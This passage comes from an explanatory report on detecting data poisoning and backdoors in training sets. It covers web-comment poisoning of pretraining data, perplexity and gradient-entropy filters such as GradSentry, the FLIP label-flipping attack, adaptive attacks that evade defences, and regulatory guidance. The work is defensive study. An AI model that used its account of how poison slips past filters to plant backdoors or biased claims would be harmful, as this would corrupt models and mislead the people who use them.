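Only 5.5% of the pages with planted comments survived filtering, but only 7.2% of the same kind of page survived with its original comments, so the poison had little effect on whether a page was removed. The filters still force an attacker to try more pages. Many sites also have no comments, and text extraction loses some comments, so Graf and colleagues estimate that about 0.13% of attempts would reach the training set. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in.

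Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish and similar poison but kept about two thirds of the planted claims, such as the claim that one car maker is better than another. Those claims strongly affected pretrained models, but the effect largely faded after instruction training. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, planted claims making up 0.1% of tokens raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points before instruction training and by less than 3 points after it.

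*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that people already use against companies that collect web data. One tool serves code that looks normal, though 66.5% of the sampled files had made-up facts, misused functions or broken logic. Even so, 93.6% passed a public set of filters for code, compared with 95.0% of real code. Another tool traps web crawlers in endless generated pages. Only 16.4% of its output passed filters for text at first, but a trivial change in formatting raised this to 91.9%. Text from such tools has reached Common Crawl, and one page has appeared in FineWeb, a widely used pretraining set.

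Perplexity is a popular way to look for unusual text. If a model gives the tokens in a four-token sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the sentence's perplexity is the fourth root of 2 × 4 × 4 × 8 = 256, which is 4. Replacing the last token with a rare trigger that has a probability of 1/2,048 raises the perplexity to 16. But in a 400-token document with a perplexity of 4, the same replacement raises it only to about 4.06. Perplexity is therefore better at finding long stretches of gibberish than a short trigger in a long text, which it detects poorly.

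Fluent poisoned text is often more predictable than harmless text, perhaps because language models write much of it. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), biased answers planted in instruction data had an average perplexity of 7.8, while the harmless answers averaged 14.1. A filter that removes the text with the highest perplexity would remove the harmless answers first.

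*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) measured detection on three data sets with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as the scorer. The AUROC was 0.41 on exam questions, 0.10 on tweets and 0.08 on prompts that models tend to refuse needlessly. Ranking examples by their loss in a model already fine-tuned on the poison did even worse, with an AUROC of at most 0.03 on all three.

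On two of these sets, flagging the most predictable text instead would have given an AUROC of about 0.9. But that rule would miss gibberish, and a developer who doesn't know which attack was used can't tell which end of the ranking to delete. Deleting both ends would remove more good text.

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) found a similar weakness in a related setting, detecting web pages rewritten to influence AI search results. A perplexity filter flagged 15 of the 616 manipulated pages and 252 of the 5,544 harmless ones. The table compares the measured rates.

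| Filter | Material | Planted or manipulated text removed | Ordinary text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web quality filters (Graf and colleagues) | pages with comments | 94.5% | 92.8% |
| Code filters (Zhang and colleagues) | program files | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Perplexity (*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*) | exam questions | 2.8% | under 5% |
| Perplexity (same) | tweets | 0% | under 5% |
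| Perplexity (same) | needlessly refused prompts | 0% | under 5% |
| Perplexity (*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*) | search results | 2.4% | 4.5% |

The high figure in the first line is no better than the low ones below it, because those filters also discarded ordinary pages at nearly that rate. None of these filters is much better than deleting text at random, and most of the perplexity filters are worse.

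### Word counts and language-model judges

A word-frequency filter compares the suspect data with a trusted collection. For each word $w$ it calculates

$$\text{ratio}(w) = \frac{\text{count of } w \text{ in the suspect data}}{\max(1,\ \text{count of } w \text{ in the trusted data})}$$

If a made-up trigger word appears 300 times in the suspect data and never in the trusted data, its ratio is 300, while the ratio for "the" is near 1 in collections of similar size. Comparing these ratios is a good way to find a repeated trigger, a web address or a ready-made phrase. It should work less well on web text, where thousands of product names and usernames also appear suddenly, and it can't find a trigger that is a writing style.

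A *language-model judge* classifies each example as suspicious or not. The financial-advice and SafeTulu experiments suggested that judges do well when the harm is plain from the text, but have much less evidence to use when each example looks harmless by itself.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, February 2026) tested both types of filter on fine-tuning data. The judge first reads 1,000 examples to identify suspicious themes, then removes the examples that match them. Both filters stopped standard poisoning attacks, but the paper also reports that a poisoned instruction set can survive eleven data-level defences, even when the defender knows about the attack.

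Even when a text looks harmless, its source may help show whether it was poisoned. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing older and newer copies of a page to find sudden additions. They haven't measured how well any of these methods would work.

### GradSentry

For fine-tuning data, a developer can also examine how each example would change the model. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, look at the gradient of the output layer, the last layer of a language model, which turns its internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. For one example, this gradient is a large table of numbers:

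$$G = \sum_{t}(p_t - e_{y_t})\,h_t^{\top}$$

Here $h_t$ is the model's internal state just before token $t$, $p_t$ is its list of predicted probabilities, and $e_{y_t}$ is the list it should have predicted, with 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Each token therefore adds its prediction error multiplied by $h_t$.

Any such table splits into independent directions, each with a *singular value* that measures its strength. A few large singular values mean that the example pushes the model in only a few directions. GradSentry measures how evenly the push is spread:

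1. Calculate the gradient for one example. To save time, keep only the first eighth of its rows and the first eighth of its columns.
2. Find the 16 largest singular values, $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_{16}$.
3. Divide each by their total, so that the resulting shares $p_j$ add up to 1.
4. Calculate the *normalised entropy* of the shares:

$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j$$

5. Draw a smoothed histogram of the scores for all the examples. If it has two humps, put the cut-off at the lowest point between them. Otherwise, use 0.7.
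6. Remove every example that scores above the cut-off.

Suppose one direction has a share of 0.85 and the other fifteen have 0.01 each. The sum is 0.85 × 0.163 + 15 × 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.829. Dividing by log 16, which is 2.773, gives a score of 0.30. If all sixteen directions have an equal share of 0.0625, the sum is 2.773 and the score is 1. An even spread over eight directions gives a score of 0.75, slightly above the fallback cut-off.

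Zhao and colleagues argue that the difference arises because a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, while a poisoned one has to preserve the normal answer and also link the trigger to the attacker's text, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

Tests of the method used Llama-2-7B and four question-and-answer datasets, each with 3,400 to 5,000 training examples, 10% of them poisoned. The four attacks used rare tokens, a fixed sentence, several trigger words in different parts of the prompt, or a biblical writing style. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 50% to 99.5% of the time.

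The main competitors rely on clustering. CUBE groups examples by the model's internal states. GraCeFul also starts from the output-layer gradients, but it converts them to frequencies, compresses them and then clusters all the examples. The table gives ranges across the four attacks, in per cent. WebQA, a set of web-search questions, has its own columns because its results were so different. The last column comes from a separate test on unpoisoned data.

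| Method | WebQA: poisons found | WebQA: F1 | Other sets: poisons found | Other sets: F1 | Clean data kept when nothing was poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 100 | 49–53 | 98–100 | 31–71 | 73 |
| GraCeFul | 89–90 | 94–95 | 98–100 | 99–100 | 79 |
| GradSentry | 100 | 70–73 | 100 | 97–100 | 97 |

GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of attack and data set, and none of the attacks worked after retraining. On WebQA, however, its F1 score implies a precision of only 54–58%, so it deleted roughly 250 to 300 of the 3,061 clean examples along with the 340 poisoned ones. GraCeFul deleted almost no clean examples but missed 35 to 39 poisoned ones.

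Neither kind of mistake mattered much. The poisoned examples that GraCeFul missed on WebQA were too few to plant the backdoor, and the attack success rate there was also zero. GradSentry's models were slightly more accurate than GraCeFul's in all four WebQA tests despite the lost data. Both did far better than ONION, an older defence that uses perplexity to find and delete out-of-place words. With ONION, accuracy fell by 8 to 25 percentage points, and the biblical-style attack still succeeded more than 92% of the time.

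GradSentry scores each example separately, so it doesn't need the poison to form a small, distinct cluster. It found all the poisons at every share of poisoned data tested between 1% and 90%, although its average F1 was only 82 when the share was 5% or less. When more than half of the data was poisoned, its average F1 was 99, compared with 50 or lower for CUBE and GraCeFul.

These results are less general than they look because every attack had the same conspicuous target output, an answer that ended with an invitation to click on a link. A simple text search or a word count would probably have found all the poisoned text, and Zhao and colleagues didn't include either in the comparison.

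The shared output could also raise the entropy simply by making the answers longer. The gradient is a sum with one term per token, so if training counts only the answer's tokens, as is common in fine-tuning, the gradient for a two-token answer has at most two nonzero singular values. Its score can't exceed log 2 / log 16, or 0.25. Adding a dozen tokens about a link raises that limit above 0.9, whether or not the addition is harmful. GradSentry may therefore partly be detecting long answers among short ones. A test with long, harmless answers would settle the question, which matters a great deal for instruction data because good answers there often run to hundreds of tokens.

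Zhao and colleagues tested an attack that was designed with knowledge of their method and surrounded the poison with more ordinary content. GradSentry still found every poisoned example, but the target output was the same. They did not test an attacker who directly optimises the poisoned examples for low entropy, and leave this for future work.

They also leave open whether the method works on pretraining data. Ordinary web text is likely to be a harder problem than computing time, because web pages are long and varied enough to have high entropy without any poison. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, one processor would take 8 to 19 months to process a billion short documents, but a thousand processors could finish in less than a day.

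## From a suspicion score to a safer model

A filter that can score a billion documents in a day is useful only if its scores rank bad examples above good ones, the cut-off removes most of the bad examples without discarding too much good data, and the retrained model behaves better. Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. In Rosser and Lee's test, EK-FAC found 71% of the risky financial advice, but deleting what it flagged helped only slightly more than deleting examples at random.

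### How rare poisons change the meaning of a flag

Take a detector with a true positive rate of 99.5% and a false positive rate of 2%, about as good as SCR was on CIFAR-10. If $b$ is the share of bad examples in the data, $r$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

The detector gives very different results on two data sets:

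| | 50,000 images, 500 poisons | 10 million documents, 250 poisons |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons flagged | 498 | 249 |
| Clean examples flagged | 990 | 199,995 |
| Share of flagged examples that are poisons | about 1 in 3 | about 1 in 800 |
| Poisons missed | 2 or 3 | about 1 |

In both cases, a flag multiplies the odds that an example is poisoned by 99.5/2, or about 50. For the images, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to about 1 to 2. For the documents, they start at 1 to 39,999 and rise only to about 1 to 800. The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.0025% for half of the flagged documents to be poisoned.

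How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. Deleting all 200,000 removes 2% of the collection and leaves one poisoned document, far fewer than the 250 that planted a backdoor in the pretraining study. Deletion is therefore a reasonable choice here, even though nearly every deleted document is harmless. Reading the flagged documents at one a minute would take over 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. If the developer instead accused whoever wrote them of sabotage, 799 out of 800 accusations would be wrong.

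A second detector with the same rates would reduce the false alarms to about 4,000 and raise the precision to about 1 in 17, while still catching 99% of the poisons. This assumes that the detectors make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both will often flag the same unusual documents.

### An attack that changes only labels

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, October 2026) follows one attack, FLIP, through all of these stages and tests defences against it. FLIP plants a backdoor by changing the labels of training images without altering the images themselves. The trigger is a faint pattern of stripes that appears only in inputs given to the finished model.

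To choose the labels, the attacker first trains networks on data with an ordinary backdoor and records how their parameters change. The attacker then adjusts the labels of the untouched images until training on them would change a network's parameters in much the same way. Finally, the attacker flips the labels of the images whose adjusted labels most strongly favour a wrong class.

Dey and Islam used 1,500 flipped labels in CIFAR-10, or 3% of the data. In the "truck-to-deer" version, the goal was for the network to classify trucks with the trigger as deer. It did so 99.7% of the time, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.6% to 89.5%. In the "dog-to-cat" version, the attack success rate was 94.7%.

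They then looked for the flipped labels with two simple scores. One was the neighbour vote, with 20 neighbours. The other compared each image with class averages:

$$\text{score}(i) = \max_c\, f_i\cdot\mu_c \;-\; f_i\cdot\mu_{y_i}$$

Here $f_i$ is the image's feature vector, $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, and $y_i$ is the image's label. A high score means another class fits the image better. Images with flipped labels distort the averages, so Dey and Islam's preferred version drops the 20% of each class furthest from its average and recalculates the average.

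Dey and Islam kept the scores and labels the same and changed only the feature space. These are the results for dog-to-cat, where guessing would give an AUPRC of 0.03:

| Source of the features | Neighbour vote: AUROC | Neighbour vote: AUPRC | Class averages: AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the flipped labels | 0.546 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels | 0.967 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
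| Network trained on the correct labels | 0.995 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The last line is a control, since a developer with the correct labels would have nothing to look for. It rules out the explanation that a small classifier's features are bad at this task. The network in the first line had the same design, but learning the flipped labels had moved the mislabelled dogs' features in among the cats'. Li and colleagues saw the same effect with ordinary labelling errors.

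The advice to use features that never depended on the labels applies only to methods that check labels. Activation clustering instead looks within each class for a group of examples that the backdoor has set apart. In the dog-to-cat test, its AUROC within the class that received the flipped labels was 0.903 on the poisoned network's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's. DINOv2 had never learned the backdoor, so its features contained no such group.

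### What the cut-off costs

Dey and Islam also counted how many clean images each method would delete in order to catch 90% of the flipped ones:

| Method | Truck-to-deer | Dog-to-cat |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages on DINOv2 | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | never reached 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | never reached 90% |
| Loss of the poisoned network | 14,382 | 29,393 |

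SPECTRE isn't given the class the attacker chose, so it deleted a fifth of every class in the truck-to-deer test, although most of the flipped images were in one class. When Dey and Islam gave it the class in the dog-to-cat test, it caught 83% of the flipped images and deleted 1,739 clean ones, which is close to the result for class averages. The truck-to-deer comparison is also slightly unfair to SPECTRE, because 1,445 of the 10,000 images it deleted were flipped, so it caught 96% of the flipped images, not 90%. That difference explains little of the gap between 69 and 8,555 clean images deleted.

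More seriously, no developer could achieve the figure of 69 on purpose, because finding the cut-off that catches exactly 90% requires knowing which labels are false. When Dey and Islam retrained the network, they used a rule that doesn't require this knowledge. They counted the images for which most neighbours had a different label, and deleted that many images from the top of the class-average ranking. For truck-to-deer, they deleted 2,981 images. Only 1,500 labels were false, so at least 1,481 of the deleted images were clean.

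These are the results after retraining, averaged over three runs:

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck-to-deer | none | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| | class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog-to-cat | none | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| | class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

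Even a network trained on correct labels classified 6.1% of the dogs with the trigger as cats, because dogs and cats look alike. The class-average method therefore removed most, but not all, of the dog-to-cat backdoor.

The same resemblance helps the attacker. In DINOv2's feature space, 265 of the dogs have at least as many cats as other animals among their neighbours, so labelling one of them "cat" doesn't look suspicious. No truck has such a high share of deer among its neighbours. Dey and Islam tested two more pairs of classes, with 72 and 82 such images. The attack success rate after cleaning was about 24% for all three pairs, so the number of lookalikes didn't predict how much of the backdoor would survive. The presence of any lookalikes may predict it, but CIFAR-10 has 29 pairs without them, and Dey and Islam tested only one, truck-to-deer.

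DINOv2 also saves time. Running it on the whole data set took about 8% as long as training the network once. SPECTRE first needs a network trained on the suspect data, so a developer who uses SPECTRE has to train twice.

### Why a higher AUROC can go with a worse model

Dey and Islam had each method delete the same number of images, 2,728 in the dog-to-cat test, so that only the choice of images differed. They also gave the DINOv2 features to confident learning, which compares labels with out-of-sample predictions.

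| Method | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour vote | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
| Class averages | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |

A developer who chose a method by AUROC would have picked either of the other two over class averages, and the backdoor would have worked more than twice as often as it did with class averages.

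AUROC covers the whole ranking, but deletion affects only the top of it. Suppose that 1,500 of 50,000 images are poisoned and that the developer will delete the 2,728 most suspicious. Method A ranks 1,200 poisons at the very top and scatters the other 300 further down, so that on average a quarter of the clean images rank above them. Its AUROC is 1 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.95. Method B ranks all 1,500 poisons together, just below the most suspicious 4% of the clean images (1,940 images), so its AUROC is 0.96. With A, the developer deletes the 1,200 poisons at the top and leaves at most 300. With B, the first 1,940 deletions are all clean images, so the developer deletes only 788 poisons and leaves 712, even though B has the higher AUROC.

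AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the ranking, and using it would have led to the right choice of method here, but it isn't a reliable guide either. In the truck-to-deer test, the neighbour vote and confident learning had similar AUPRCs of 0.614 and 0.584, yet the attack success rates after retraining were 8.6% and 51.3%. This may be because some flipped labels contribute much more to the backdoor than others, which neither measure takes into account.

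Some of the reversals that Dey and Islam report are less convincing. A refined version of the neighbour vote had a higher AUROC and AUPRC than the original, but the dog-to-cat attack success rate was 56.9% with the refined version and 53.6% with the original. They give only one figure for each, and repeated runs with the class-average method had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so a gap of 3.3 points could easily be due to chance. The gap between 25.7% and 67.3% is far too large to be due to chance.

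### Why catching more poisons can stop helping

In another dog-to-cat test, the attacker knew about the class-average method and chose label flips that it would rank as harmless. Two defenders each deleted 5% of the data. One caught 28% of the flipped labels and the other caught 45%, but after retraining, the attack success rates were 24.2% and 22.2%, a difference that could not be distinguished from chance with three runs. Dey and Islam conclude that removal "saturates".

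A likely explanation is that, as in the pretraining study, deletion has little effect until too few poisons remain for the network to learn the trigger. Eventually further deletion stops helping, because only ordinary errors remain, like the 6.1% of dogs that look like cats. Removing the last poisons also tends to require deleting more clean images, because those poisons fit their false labels best.

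But the test compares only 28% with 45%. It doesn't show that going from 45% to 95% wouldn't help, and removing every false label certainly would. Dey and Islam could have tested a larger increase, because another automatic cut-off for the neighbour vote caught 95.7% of the original dog-to-cat flips by deleting 5,917 images, but they didn't retrain the network on the remaining images.

The paper acknowledges other limits. It covers one data set, one network design, one number of flipped labels and one trigger that worked properly. A second trigger reached an attack success rate of only 32% before any defence, compared with 99.9% in the original FLIP paper. DINOv2 also has an unusual advantage on CIFAR-10 because it learned from web pictures of the same kinds of things. A simple neighbour vote on its features classifies 96.3% of the images correctly. It may be much less useful for medical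 scans or satellite images. The class-average method performed best against the ordinary attack but worst against an attacker who knew how the method worked.

### What 183 papers tested

Many studies of defences leave out the evidence a developer would need to judge them. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. Almost 60% of the defences inspect or repair a model after training, about a third act during training, and under 5% clean the data beforehand.

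| What the papers did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10 | 73% |
| Tested on ImageNet | about 20% |
| Considered an attacker who adapts to the defence | 58% |
| Reported the attack success rate | 65% at AI conferences, 80% at security conferences |
| Reported accuracy on ordinary inputs | 48% at AI conferences, 39% at security conferences |
| Reported the running time | about 5% |
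| Measured how well the attack was hidden | 5% (9 papers) |

(The review's introduction and conclusion disagree on whether the 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10 among other data sets or used nothing else.)

The attacks were mostly old and easy to see. The most common were BadNets and Blend, which mixes a faint second picture into the image, and the five most popular attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. Most tests used dirty-label poisoning. The defences often required resources that a developer may lack, such as a supply of clean data, extra trained models or known examples of the poison.

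The most important gap is in the accuracy figures, because a paper that reports only the attack success rate can make a defence look good even if the defence ruins the model. Most of the papers also didn't discuss the effect of applying the defence to unpoisoned data, which is probably the usual case.

Abad and colleagues ran this test as part of some 2,800 experiments on 15 defences. On CIFAR-100 with no poison, average accuracy ranged from 82.4% with the least harmful defence to 3.6% with the most harmful. It was 69.1% with spectral signatures and 12.6% with Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the data. A developer who had seen only these results would have rejected Metasift, but on ImageNet it was the only defence that worked well, keeping accuracy between roughly 66% and 80% and the attack success rate at 1% or less.

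Spectral signatures did worse as the poison became more common. On CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate after the defence rose from 41% with 0.5% of the data poisoned to 95% with 20% poisoned. When the researchers repeated one test ten times, the attack success rate varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences. They used each defence's default settings, which probably made some look worse than they would after careful tuning, but a developer with no known poison to tune on would be in much the same position.

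### The cost of deleting good examples

Losing good examples of every kind does surprisingly little damage. In Dey and Islam's truck-to-deer test, SPECTRE deleted 8,555 clean images, or 18% of the clean data. The retrained network was still 90.9% accurate, less than two percentage points below a network trained on the full set with correct labels.

Deleting examples does much more harm when they have something in common. In Dharmasiri and colleagues' Waterbirds test, which deleted 60% of the data, keeping only the pictures with the lowest EL2N scores gave about half the worst-group accuracy of keeping the same number at random. Few developers would delete that much to remove poison, so the damage should normally be smaller. SCR's false alarms, for example, lowered accuracy on the attacked class by only a few points.

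A low average false positive rate does not protect against this. Among 49,500 clean examples, a rate of 2% means 990 false alarms. If a group makes up 1% of those examples, the detector could delete all 495 of its members, and they would account for only half of the false alarms. The bank's retired farmer belongs to such a group. Dey and Islam, like many others, give only the overall accuracy of the retrained network, so their results would not show such a loss.

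A developer can look for the problem by calculating the false positive rate separately for each group in the trusted reference set. Suppose that, among the hundred applications that senior officers reviewed, the bank's detector flags 1 of the 80 from North and 4 of the 20 from South. The overall rate is 5%, but the rate for South is 20%. Twenty applications are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is a good reason to check the South flags before deleting anything. This method works only for groups that the developer has thought of and can identify.

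### Relabelling, down-weighting and review

Dey and Islam tested only deletion. They suggest relabelling and down-weighting as the next things to try, since deletion stopped helping.

Relabelling needs better precision than deletion does. Suppose the 500 poisons among the 50,000 images all have wrong labels. If the developer automatically relabels everything that the detector flags, 498 wrong labels become correct and 990 correct labels become wrong. The data set then has about twice as many wrong labels as before. Automatic relabelling reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong.

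Relabelling all 2,981 images flagged by Dey and Islam's practical cut-off for truck-to-deer would leave at least 1,481 wrong labels, almost as many as the 1,500 that the attacker planted. The new errors would probably not create a backdoor, because a backdoor requires carefully chosen flips, but they would still lower accuracy. The stricter cut-off, which flags 1,419 images, would leave only 219 wrong labels, of which 150 were missed and 69 are new. A developer who wants to relabel examples should therefore flag fewer of them than one who wants to delete them.

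When the new label is right, relabelling can do more good than deletion. Deleting row 4 would only remove one piece of evidence that an ending of 77 means a good borrower, while correcting its label to "bad risk" would also give the bank's model evidence that the ending means nothing. FLIP leaves the images unchanged, so correcting all the labels would restore the original data set.

Down-weighting suspicious data is a compromise between keeping and deleting it. It suits random errors, whose harm depends roughly on their share of the data, but looks less suitable for backdoors. If 2,500 poisoned documents at a tenth of their normal weight act like 250 at full weight, they could still be enough to plant the backdoor in the pretraining study. That study didn't vary the weights, so this equivalence is a guess.

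Human review is practical for the images, since checking the 1,488 flagged ones at ten seconds each would take about four hours. But if the 500 poisons had correct labels and the reviewers missed 86% of them, as in the experiment that Han and colleagues cite, the reviewers would put about 430 of the 498 flagged poisons back into the training data.

Review is much more useful when the reviewer can check a row against outside evidence, such as the bank's ledger. The bank could combine the methods by deleting suspicious rows where it has plenty of similar ones, sending suspicious rows from small groups to a reviewer, and relabelling only where the ledger shows the label is wrong. It should then compare the retrained model with one trained after deleting the same number of rows at random, because any deletion changes a model somewhat.

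### What official guidance and EU law ask for

Governments have begun to set expectations for training data, though mostly in general terms. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises developers to record where data come from and to use digital signatures and file fingerprints to detect tampering. It also recommends looking for anomalies and cleaning the data before every round of training or fine-tuning, auditing the data regularly for bias, and making sure they are representative. Curators of a published collection should remove any file that has changed or flag it for review.

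The agencies call the filtering of web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor" and say that prescribing exact methods is impractical for now. They suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small quantity of poison, but the pretraining study a few months later found that extra clean text gave no protection.

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples such as credit scoring that can deny someone a loan and software that sorts job applications or marks exams. The amended text on the Commission's *Article 10* page requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and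 free of errors. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that June (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also allows developers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. A private bank whose scoring model is in use before 2 December 2027 will have to comply with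 the postponed duties only if it significantly changes the model's design after that date.
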